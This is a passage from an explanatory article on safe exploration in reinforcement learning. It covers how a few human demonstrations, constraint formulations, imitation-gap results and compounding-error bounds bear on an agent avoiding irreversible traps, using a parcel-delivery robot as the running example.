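# Learning safe exploration from a small number of human demonstrations

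## Why trial and error is dangerous and what demonstrations can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a *state* (its situation), chooses an *action* and receives a numerical *reward* that measures how well things went. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. To find a policy that collects a large total reward, the agent has to try actions, and some of them may damage the agent, its surroundings or people. Safe exploration is the study of how to limit that damage. One proposed remedy is to give the agent a small number of *demonstrations* before it starts, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from a demonstrator, usually a person, who behaves acceptably.

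Suppose a robot must learn to carry parcels, without a map, through a building where some floors end in unmarked drops, such as a stairwell with no gate or the edge of a loading dock. Its state is its position and sensor readings, its actions are small movements, and it earns a reward for each delivery. If it settles on the first route that works, it may never find a shortcut through the workshop, so it has to *explore*, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them.

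Common exploration methods ignore danger. An epsilon-greedy agent follows its current best guess most of the time and picks a random action otherwise. The R-max algorithm treats anything the agent has not tried enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, which makes an unvisited ledge as attractive as an unvisited corridor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that more sophisticated strategies could do more harm than random ones, because the agent pursues a bad plan consistently.

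A mistake in a video game lowers the score, but a mistake in a physical system can be irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration algorithms with proven guarantees require an *ergodic* environment, one in which every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Informally, this means the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Physical systems often violate this assumption. A crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it was, and a parcel robot that falls into a stairwell cannot climb out. A *trap* is a state from which the agent cannot recover, whatever it does next.

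### What counts as safe

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the harm or undesirable behaviour that arises from an algorithm's learning process. This definition sets no threshold for harm, which most technical work needs. A more usable definition is exploration that keeps harm within a stated limit during learning as well as afterwards. Researchers have stated this limit in several ways that are not equivalent.

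Moldovan and Abbeel tie safety to the way home. A careful skier does the same, staying off a slope that ends in a valley with no lift. Suppose the agent starts from a home state $s_0$, explores under a policy $\pi_o$, and gets a recall signal at time $T$, when it stands in state $S_T$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta ,$$

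where the probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. A single return policy has to serve for all the environments the agent considers possible. Their example is an agent that knows for certain that a way back exists but gives even odds to two candidates for it. Going there is unsafe, despite the certainty. They also show that a list of safe states is not enough in general, since the same state and action can belong to a safe policy and to an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent passes through. Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check, and in doing so it may forbid some exploration that would have been fine.

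*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests whether an agent can reach a state without passing through an unsafe one and whether it can then return by a safe route. Without the second test, the agent can enter a safe state from which every move is unsafe.

A second family of definitions puts the limit in a budget. A *Markov decision process* describes the agent's problem with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for harmful events and a budget $d$. As Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write it, the agent seeks the policy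 $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

This only requires the final policy to be safe. For safe exploration, Wendl and colleagues require $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ that the agent runs in every episode $n$, starting with the first. The agent's reward may still be poor while it learns.

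Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for going over an edge and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, a budget of $d = 0.01$ limits the chance of a fall in any one episode to at most 1 in 100, because the probability of at least one fall cannot exceed the expected number of falls. At that limit, a thousand episodes would still include ten expected falls. Discounting loosens the constraint further, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a fall at step 100 counts for only about 0.37 of a fall at the start.

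Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common versions of the safety constraint. The loosest versions limit expected total cost, as above. Others limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require cost to stay below a threshold at every step with probability 1. Two systems that both "satisfy the safety constraint" may therefore offer very different protection.

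If one fall would destroy a robot, the natural limit on falls is zero, so the robot must avoid traps altogether. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this requirement conflicts with a common goal for learning agents, strong *asymptotic optimality*. In any computable environment, the expected reward of a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually approaches the best still attainable from wherever it has ended up. To guarantee this, the agent has to keep trying everything. If no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. An agent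 stuck at the bottom of a shaft can still meet this standard of optimality, because it may be doing as well as anything can from there.

This theorem is about infinite time and an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so it does not predict how a parcel robot will behave. The second assumption is the one to relax, because an agent that starts with some knowledge of where the danger lies has less need to try everything.

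### Why the information has to come from outside

All of these limits presuppose that the agent can tell a harmful action from a harmless one before taking it, which an agent that learns only from its own experience cannot do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) explains that under random exploration, the agent must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. Learning to predict risk has the same problem. One method the survey reviews estimates the probability of ending in an error state, but it needs repeated helicopter crashes or company bankruptcies to form the estimate. Generalisation helps somewhat. If all ledges look alike to the robot's sensors, it may learn to avoid the others, but only after falling from one.

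*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two actions, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome, because the agent can find out which is which only by making an irreversible choice. Theorists have avoided this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, by giving it prior knowledge, or by letting it ask for help. In a building with drops, the robot may not be able to recover from a fall, so it needs knowledge or help from someone else.

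Recent guarantees have not removed this need. Wendl and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays within budget in every episode with high probability, but they assume it starts with a cautious policy that satisfies the constraint.

A little outside information can be enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

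Designers can supply such knowledge as hand-written rules. The same paper describes a robot helicopter with an override that spins the propellers to gain altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, the list of possible failures is probably too long to write down. A simulator lets the agent make mistakes without causing harm, but training in a simulated building protects the robot only if the simulated drops are in the same places as the real ones. Even with an accurate simulator, some real-world exploration will probably still be necessary.

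People can also watch and intervene, but an exploring agent may take too many risky-looking actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), any algorithm in general either consults a mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, although under some conditions the agent can ask less and less. Human overseers are fallible too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* discusses two accidents with automated vehicles and attributes them more to people's failure to engage with the safety mechanism than to any technical fault in it.

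Demonstrations are attractive when acceptable behaviour is easier to show than to specify. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The novice spins the blades up slowly until the machine barely lifts, puts it straight back down, repeats this, and tries the controls only at a height from which shutting it down would still end in a safe landing. Turning that into rules means putting numbers on "barely" and "slowly" for every machine and every kind of weather, whereas a pilot can show it in a few minutes. A person can likewise show how to cross an unfamiliar building by slowing down where the light is poor and keeping away from openings in the floor.

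Demonstrations of acceptable behaviour do not include failures such as falls, however. They show what a careful person did, but not whether the actions that person did not take were dangerous, pointless or merely unnecessary that day.

### Early work on learning from a teacher

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether demonstrations could make deliberate exploration unnecessary. The leading algorithm at the time, E3, repeatedly drove a system towards the states it understood least. On an autonomous helicopter, they wrote, that would include states that lead to a crash. Their alternative has three steps:

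1. A teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner records the states and actions.
2. From all the data so far, the learner builds a model of how the system responds, and finds a policy that is near-optimal in that model.
3. The learner runs this policy on the real system. If it performs about as well as the teacher, the procedure stops. Otherwise the new data joins the old and the learner returns to step 2.

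The proof starts from the fact that, with enough demonstrations, the model accurately estimates how well the teacher's policy performs. The learner picks the policy that performs best in the model, so its choice performs at least as well there as the teacher's. If that choice then does clearly worse than the teacher's policy in reality, the model must be wrong about some of the situations the learner encountered, and the run has just collected data from them. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere that matters. Abbeel and Ng bound both the number of rounds and the amount of teaching by polynomials in the size of the problem, but this doesn't guarantee that a handful of demonstrations will be enough.

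The theorem covers performance and running time, but not the harm a failed test can do to the real machine. For safety, Abbeel and Ng relied on their experience that policies designed to perform well tend to be gentler than policies designed to learn. None of the many dozens they had flown had ever deliberately jerked the helicopter about. Their first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of the aircraft, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air.

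Ten years later, there was enough research for García and Fernández to survey. They separated methods that change what the agent maximises from methods that change how it explores. In the second group, demonstrations were used either to give the learner a head start or to derive a policy directly. García and Fernández found both uses inadequate. A head start does not protect the agent later, when it explores beyond what the teacher showed and meets states it knows nothing about. They saw a possible answer in advice from a teacher during learning, the approach behind the algorithm they had introduced in 2012 in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*.

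*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested training a baseline policy on a small set of demonstrations and, if the agent must learn more, limiting how far its exploration strays from that baseline. The paper left open how to measure that distance and how small the set could be.

### Twenty walks through the building

Suppose the parcel robot gets 20 human demonstrations of 100 steps each, or 2,000 pairs of a state and the action a person chose in it. None of the demonstrations includes a fall. The pairs are also much less informative than 2,000 independent examples, because consecutive steps are similar and people tend to take the same corridors. The *coverage* of the demonstrations is the share of situations the robot may meet that resemble something in the recordings. Coverage may be high near the main entrance and zero in the basement.

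The robot could use those 2,000 pairs in several ways. It could copy the people, at the risk that small copying errors compound. A designer could let it depart from their behaviour but penalise it for doing so. The robot could treat the places they walked as a safe set and expand outwards, or try to infer which limits they were respecting. It could switch to a cautious policy when its own next action looks too risky. It could build a model of the building from the recordings and experiment in that model. It could also stop and ask for another demonstration in situations the recordings don't cover.

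## Demonstrating caution is different from demonstrating skill

Suppose two people are recorded carrying a parcel across a building. One has worked there for ten years, walks quickly and never goes near the loading dock. The other is visiting for the first time, walks slowly, looks round corners and stops where the light is poor. Neither falls. The visitor's recording is usually more useful to a robot that doesn't know where the drops are, because the visitor didn't know either, even though the employee's recording looks better because it is faster.

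### Four kinds of recording

*Skilled execution* comes from someone who already knows the hazards. A robot can learn from it which route to take, how fast to move and how to hold the parcel, but not how the person learned which doors to leave shut.

A *cautious exploratory demonstration* comes from someone who does not know where the hazards are and investigates with care. Moldovan and Abbeel's novice pilot gives one by barely lifting the helicopter before putting it straight back down. The robot can learn from it which actions yield information at little risk and how to respond to that information. Such a recording is a poor guide to efficient delivery, because a visitor who is exploring a building takes detours. After a few walks, the visitor knows the building and stops exploring. Twenty recordings of one person in one building may therefore include only three or four that show exploration,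 and recording twenty people on their first visit would probably give better data for the same effort.

Careful exploration may never turn up a hazard. Suppose one unfamiliar corridor in 50 has a rotten floor, and each of 20 demonstrations includes one floor test. The chance that every test passes is $0.98^{20}$, about two-thirds, and the robot then never sees what to do when a floor gives way. It could learn this from a demonstration of *recovery from a near-miss*, in which a person's foot goes through the floor and they shift their weight back, retreat and find another way. Such recordings are hard to collect on purpose because staging one exposes someone to the hazard. They are also biased toward successes, because a failed recovery is an accident. A robot that has seen only successful recoveries may treat a foot through the floor as a minor event.

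In a *deliberate violation*, the demonstrator crosses the limit on purpose, usually in a simulator, to show where it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) requires two kinds of data before an agent starts learning online: runs that reach the goal, to teach it how to get there, and runs that intentionally break the constraints, to teach it the bounds of its safe set. In the paper's experiments, programs rather than people produced both kinds. Violations need a label so that the agent does not copy them.

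### Two corridors

Suppose every building has two identical-looking corridors from the lobby to the lift, and one contains a trap. The trap is on the left in half the buildings and on the right in the rest. The robot will work in a building it has never seen.

An informed demonstrator has read the plans of each building and walks straight down the safe corridor. Half of the recordings turn left, half turn right, and nothing visible in the lobby predicts which. The robot learns by behaviour cloning, which means supervised training to predict the demonstrator's action. If it goes left with probability $q$, its average prediction loss is

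$$L(q) = -\tfrac12 \log q - \tfrac12 \log (1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = \tfrac12$. The robot therefore tosses a coin and ends up in the trap half the time, although every recording it learned from was safe. More data of this kind doesn't help. With 20,000 recordings instead of 20, its estimate would only settle closer to one half.

An uninformed demonstrator picks a corridor at random and presses the floor with a pole. If the floor holds, they walk on, and if it gives, they take the other corridor. Each of these choices depends on something the robot can also sense, so a perfect copy with a reliable test never falls. For an imperfect copy, let $s$ be the probability that the robot skips the test and $m$ the probability that the test misses a trap, and suppose there are no false alarms. The robot falls with probability

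$$\tfrac12\big[s + (1-s)\,m\big].$$

With $s = 0.02$ and $m = 0.01$ this is about 1.5%, compared with 50% for the robot that copied the expert.

The robot needs a memory for this to work. Once the pole is back up, the lobby looks the same as it did before the test, so a policy that reacts only to the current view has no record of the result.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, studied teachers who know more than their students. They call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns the *imitation gap*. Let $s$ be the full state and $f(s)$ the part of it that the student can observe. They prove that a student who imitates perfectly, and who can represent any policy based on $f(s)$, learns

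$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S)=o\big],$$

the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that look like $o$ to the student. In the lobby, that is the average of "always left" and "always right".

Their example "Poisoned Doors" is a harsher version of the two corridors. One door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which the agent can discover by trial and error. The remaining doors are unlocked. One of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good one changes at random every episode. An agent without information about which door is good does best to learn the code and take the reward of 1. The expert has that information, so it opens the good door immediately and never enters the code. Its imitator picks at random among the unlocked doors. With $N$ doors in total, its expected reward is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, or −2/3 for four doors.

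The code corresponds to the floor test. It is the right choice for an agent that lacks the expert's knowledge, but it never appears in the expert's recordings because the expert doesn't need it. Further training can't easily fix this omission. Weihs and colleagues point out that an agent that imitates the expert and then switches to reinforcement learning is worse off than one that never imitated, because it has to unlearn the habit of opening doors before it can find the code by chance.

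In experiments on this task, imitation alone scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and combinations of the two stayed below zero. The paper's own method, ADVISOR, reached 1, the best an uninformed agent can do. It trains a second, purely imitative policy alongside the main one and measures the distance $d$ between that policy's action probabilities and the teacher's in each state. The weight on imitation is $e^{-\alpha d}$ for a constant $\alpha$, so the main policy mostly imitates where $d$ is small and mostly learns from reward where $d$ is large. This works well in a simulator, but in a real building the robot would go back to trial and error in the lobby, the only place where doing so can destroy it.

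A result from a simpler experiment may matter more for safety. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the student and teacher could see in a grid with a hidden goal. The student's policy was near-optimal when both saw equally far, but much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. This favours choosing a demonstrator who knows about as much as the agent will. However, the teachers were computed planners, and nobody has shown that a human demonstrator's extra knowledge does as much damage.

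### Mistaking an action for evidence

The imitator of the informed demonstrator also mistakes the result of its own coin toss for evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the prize box, and a model learns the joint probabilities of boxes, choices and outcomes from watching. While the expert is choosing, the model is right to conclude that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. When the model chooses, it picks at random, applies the same rule to its own pick and becomes certain of a prize. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

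Let $\theta$ be the hidden layout, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The first is correct for someone else's informed action. The second is correct for the agent's own action. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the agent imposed without knowing $\theta$. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out because a coin toss carries no information about the layout.

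This could be fatal in the corridor. Suppose the floor creaks with probability 0.8 in a corridor with a trap and 0.1 in a safe one, and that the informed demonstrator chose the safe corridor 99% of the time. The robot tosses its coin, enters the left corridor and hears a creak. The correct probability that it is heading for the trap is $0.8/0.9$, or 89%. A robot that treats its own choice as the demonstrator's calculates about 7% and keeps going.

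When the agent can observe the hidden layout, the two formulas agree and the delusion disappears. They also agree when the demonstrator was uninformed, because the demonstrator's choices then depended on the layout only through recorded test results, so the troublesome factor cancels. A cautious exploratory demonstration therefore avoids both the delusion and the coin toss.

Ortega and colleagues' fix for informed demonstrations is to treat past actions as interventions. The agent then behaves like *Thompson sampling*: it draws one hypothesis according to its current probability, acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. Under broad conditions this converges to the expert's behaviour. But the first draw in the lobby is still a coin toss, so the robot may fall down the shaft before it can use what it learns.

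### Copying the search itself

If a robot can copy one floor test, it may be able to copy a whole course of investigation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, did this with machine learners as the demonstrators. They trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on many separate tasks and kept each agent's complete history, from its first clumsy episodes to its last competent ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict each action from the history before it:

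$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ runs over the histories, $\theta$ now stands for the network's parameters, $h_{t-1}$ is everything up to the previous step and $o_t$ is the current observation. This is still behaviour cloning, but the network can only predict well if it captures how the learner changes its behaviour in response to results. On a new task its parameters stay fixed, and it improves by reading the record of its own attempts. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*.

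The tasks were finding an invisible goal in a dark grid, finding an invisible key and then an invisible door, and finding a hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze. The network explored and improved in all three, in fewer steps than the learners it had copied. A second network, trained in the same way but only on expert runs, failed to explore in most settings. The first network needed a window of two to four past episodes to learn a near-optimal procedure in the key-and-door task.

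Training the network took 2,000 learning histories for the grid tasks and 4,000 for the maze. Each history was an entire training run, so this is far more data than a small set of human demonstrations. The tasks also contained no hazards, and a failed search earned no reward. Since the network imitates whatever search procedure it is trained on, if the original learner found walls by running into them, the network would presumably do the same.

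*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can learn to explore from the labels of an expert who already knows the task. Each training example for the network, called a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, consists of a batch of past interactions with a task, a state, and the best action in that state according to the expert. Lee, Xie and colleagues tested it on problems resembling a slot machine with five levers of unknown average payout. Given a fixed batch of past pulls, the network chose about as well as Thompson sampling, and when it had to gather its own data, it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms. They also prove that under certain conditions its behaviour is equivalent to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling.

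The network avoids the self-delusion because the pulls it reads during training were random, so it doesn't learn to treat a pull as a hint from an expert. But it doesn't avoid the trap. Before it has any experience of a building, the best it can do is match the expert's labels, half of which are "left". The label "test the floor" never occurs, because testing the floor is never the best action for someone who knows the answer. The method suits problems where mistakes do little harm, such as the levers, where a wrong guess uses up one pull and gives the network some information.

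### Whether anyone has tested safety

In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no earlier work on the safety of in-context reinforcement learning agents. In one environment, they placed 25 invisible obstacles in a dark grid of 81 cells, and the agent incurred a cost of 1 each time it stepped on one. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the tests, so the agent could not rely on remembered positions.

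One of Moeini and colleagues' baselines was a safe version of Algorithm Distillation, which copied the histories of a learner trained to respect a cost limit. In the grid, the baseline's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes, though more slowly than with the best method. With a simulated robot in continuous space, its reward rose but its cost didn't fall. With a simulated four-legged runner, its cost rose and its reward fell. With less training data, it behaved randomly on unfamiliar tasks. Their own method, SCARED, did better throughout, but it learns by trial and error in the training environments instead of from recordings. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check to an already trained policy of this sort. The check predicts the future cost of each candidate action, and blocks actions that are too costly for the remaining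 budget or makes them less likely.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on copied caution. The teacher is not told the goal or the hazards and has only the information the student will have. It searches more widely when more of its cost budget is left and avoids places where it has already incurred a cost. After its first reward (or, in running tasks with a hidden speed limit, its first cost), it switches to the best behaviour it knows that fits the remaining budget. In the terms used above, it is an uninformed demonstrator that becomes informed during the recording.

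Kwon and colleagues also added a correction for use after training. A small extra network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the agent chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$, where $\pi$ is the copied policy. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. The table gives the share of test episodes that went over budget for a plain copy of the teacher and for a separately trained copy that uses the correction.

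| Simulated task | Plain copy | Separate copy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, hidden goal and hazards | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car, hidden goal and hazards | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Two-legged runner, hidden speed limit | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Four-legged runner, hidden speed limit | 35.6% | 18.4% |

The corrected copy had a lower average cost than the plain one in all five environments (the four above and a dark grid) and a lower final reward in four of them. Part of the difference comes from training the two copies separately. When Kwon and colleagues compared the corrected copy with the same copy with $\lambda$ held at zero, the correction reduced the share of episodes that exceeded the budget in all five environments but lowered average cost in only four. It raised average cost for the four-legged runner, where the share of episodes over budget fell only from 21.0% to 18.4% while the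 average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23.

These rates might be tolerable for bumps and scrapes, but they are far too high for falls down a stairwell. The correction would also come too late to prevent such a fall, because it does nothing in the first episode and responds only to costs the agent has already incurred. Kwon and colleagues state that the correction does not guarantee staying within budget. Their teacher was also a program, with search rules written separately for each environment, and it supplied 32 histories for every training task. None of these experiments tested whether a few dozen recordings of careful people would teach a robot to search safely.

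### The demonstrator's reflexes, body and appetite for risk

Human caution is fitted to a human. Suppose a visitor walks at 1.5 metres per second where the light shows one metre of floor ahead. If they take 0.3 seconds to react and then slow down at 3 m/s², they stop within

$$1.5 \times 0.3 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 0.83 \text{ metres},$$

just short of any ledge they notice. A loaded robot that takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s² needs almost 1.9 metres at the same speed. If it copies the visitor's pace exactly, it goes over the edge. To copy the visitor's margin it would have to slow to just under 0.9 metres per second, and it can't work that out from the recording without knowing how both bodies stop.

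The floor test has the same weakness. A plank that holds a person of 70 kilograms may not hold a robot of 150, so a robot that copies the test perfectly may learn only that the plank would hold the person. The person and the robot may also sense different things. If the visitor slows down because of a draught from an open shaft and the robot cannot feel draughts, the visitor is an informed demonstrator after all, and the imitation gap returns. One remedy is to have the person steer the robot remotely using only its cameras, which matches what the two can sense but adds the person's reaction time to the robot's.

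The demonstrator's controls can also differ from the agent's. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had contractors explore a simulated arena while avoiding its hazards. The contractors could only press keys, but the agent could make movements of any size, so the researchers randomly varied the size of each contractor's movements to cover the agent's range. The contractors' mistakes limited the safety of the whole procedure more than the trained agent's errors did.

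Risk tolerance is harder to see in a recording than a body or a keyboard. Suppose a person's way of crossing the loading dock carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fall. At ten crossings a day, they can expect one fall in about 27 years and may reasonably accept that risk. A hundred robots that copy the habit and each cross fifty times a day will together fall about 18 times a year. Kwon and colleagues' teacher has a numerical budget, which is recorded at every step, and they compared training on many different budgets with training only on the most generous one. In the dark grid, the copies trained only on the generous budget incurred about 0.8 more cost per episode and earned less. Results in the other environments were mixed. A recording of a human contains no such number, so a robot that learns from a bold demonstrator has little information about how a more careful one would have crossed.

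## Copying the demonstrator and how small mistakes grow

Suppose the people who gave the parcel robot its 20 demonstrations knew no more than it does, steered its body through its own cameras and took only risks it should take. A robot that behaved exactly as they did would be as safe as they were. But the parcel robot has only 2,000 examples to learn from, so it will copy the people imperfectly, and a small mistake early in a walk can lead to larger ones later.

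### From recordings to a policy

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy a demonstrator, and Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe it as widely used in robotics. It works as follows:

1. A designer collects $N$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each and cuts them into pairs of a state $s$ and the action $a$ that the person chose there.
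2. The designer picks a family $\Pi$ of candidate policies, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters.
3. A training program searches the family for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions.
4. The robot runs this policy and draws each action according to its probabilities.

The simplest measure of "best" counts the pairs on which the policy and the person disagree. In practice designers often use the logarithmic loss:

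$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)} .$$

A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the recorded action a 90% probability, and about 4.6 if it gave that action a 1% probability.

Minimising this loss means choosing the policy that makes the recordings most probable. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) explains why. The probability of a whole recording is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms can be dropped because they are the same for every policy. The designer therefore needs no model of the building. But the loss doesn't account for where an action leads, so it penalises a wrong turn into an empty office as heavily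 as a wrong turn off the loading dock.

If there are few enough states to list, the policy that best fits the recordings can be written as a table. In each recorded state, the robot chooses each action as often as the people did. In a state that appears in no recording, every action fits the data equally well. A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from similar states, but the recordings can't show whether it does so correctly.

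### One mistake and the steps after it

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $e$ be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Training can make $e$ small, but the robot may still misjudge one turn and enter a corridor that nobody used in the recordings. $e$ does not measure how the robot behaves in that corridor. In the worst case, the robot makes one mistake after another until the task ends, a problem called *compounding error*.

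Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. If the robot is lost from then on, the mistake costs all of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\; e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

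which is of order $T^2e$. If the robot could get back on track immediately, each mistake would cost a single step and the total would be $Te$. For $e = 0.001$, the two cases compare as follows.

| Steps per walk | Lost steps if the robot recovers at once | Lost steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Over 100 steps, a robot that can't recover from its mistakes loses about 49 times as many steps as one that can, at the same error rate. To lose only 0.1 steps without recovery, the robot would need an error rate of about 0.00002, or one mistake in 50,000 steps.

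Most buildings lie between the two cases. A robot that strays a metre in an open hall can probably see its route again, but one that gets trapped loses all its remaining steps. One remedy is DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels states the copy has reached with the correct action (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). These labels can't help a robot that has already fallen.

### Demonstrations needed in the worst case

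Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how many demonstrations copying needs when the number of states is finite. Let $|\mathcal S|$ be the number of states, $T$ the number of steps per walk and $N$ the number of demonstrations. Each step yields a reward between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over one walk. If the demonstrator's policy $\pi^\star$ involves no randomness, the expected shortfall of the copy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

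$$J(\pi^\star)-\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat\pi)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{|\mathcal S|\,T^2}{N},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The bound comes from states that are missing from the recordings. If the demonstrator visits a state with probability $p$ at a given step, all $N$ demonstrations miss it at that step with probability $(1-p)^N$. That state therefore adds at most $p(1-p)^N < 1/N$ to the error rate. Summing over all states gives an error rate $e$ of at most $|\mathcal S|/N$, and substituting this into $T^2e$ gives the bound. For a demonstrator who sometimes varies their actions, Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same bound with an extra factor of $\log N$.

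They also prove that no method can do better in general. For every learner, some environment makes the shortfall at least a constant times $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$, even if the learner can query the demonstrator throughout $N$ of its own episodes. In a state it has never visited, the learner has no data on what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads, so it has to guess.

If a designer divides the building's floor into 500 squares, 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each give a bound of 250,000 lost steps, which guarantees nothing because a walk has only 100 steps. Ignoring the constant, the designer would need five million demonstrations to bring the bound down to one step. If the robot knew exactly how every action changes its state, another algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues would reduce the number needed to about 500,000.

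These figures are for the worst possible environment and assume no generalisation from one square to the next. Learning in real buildings is easier. Rajaraman and colleagues found that behaviour cloning solves even Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example perfectly after a single demonstration.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

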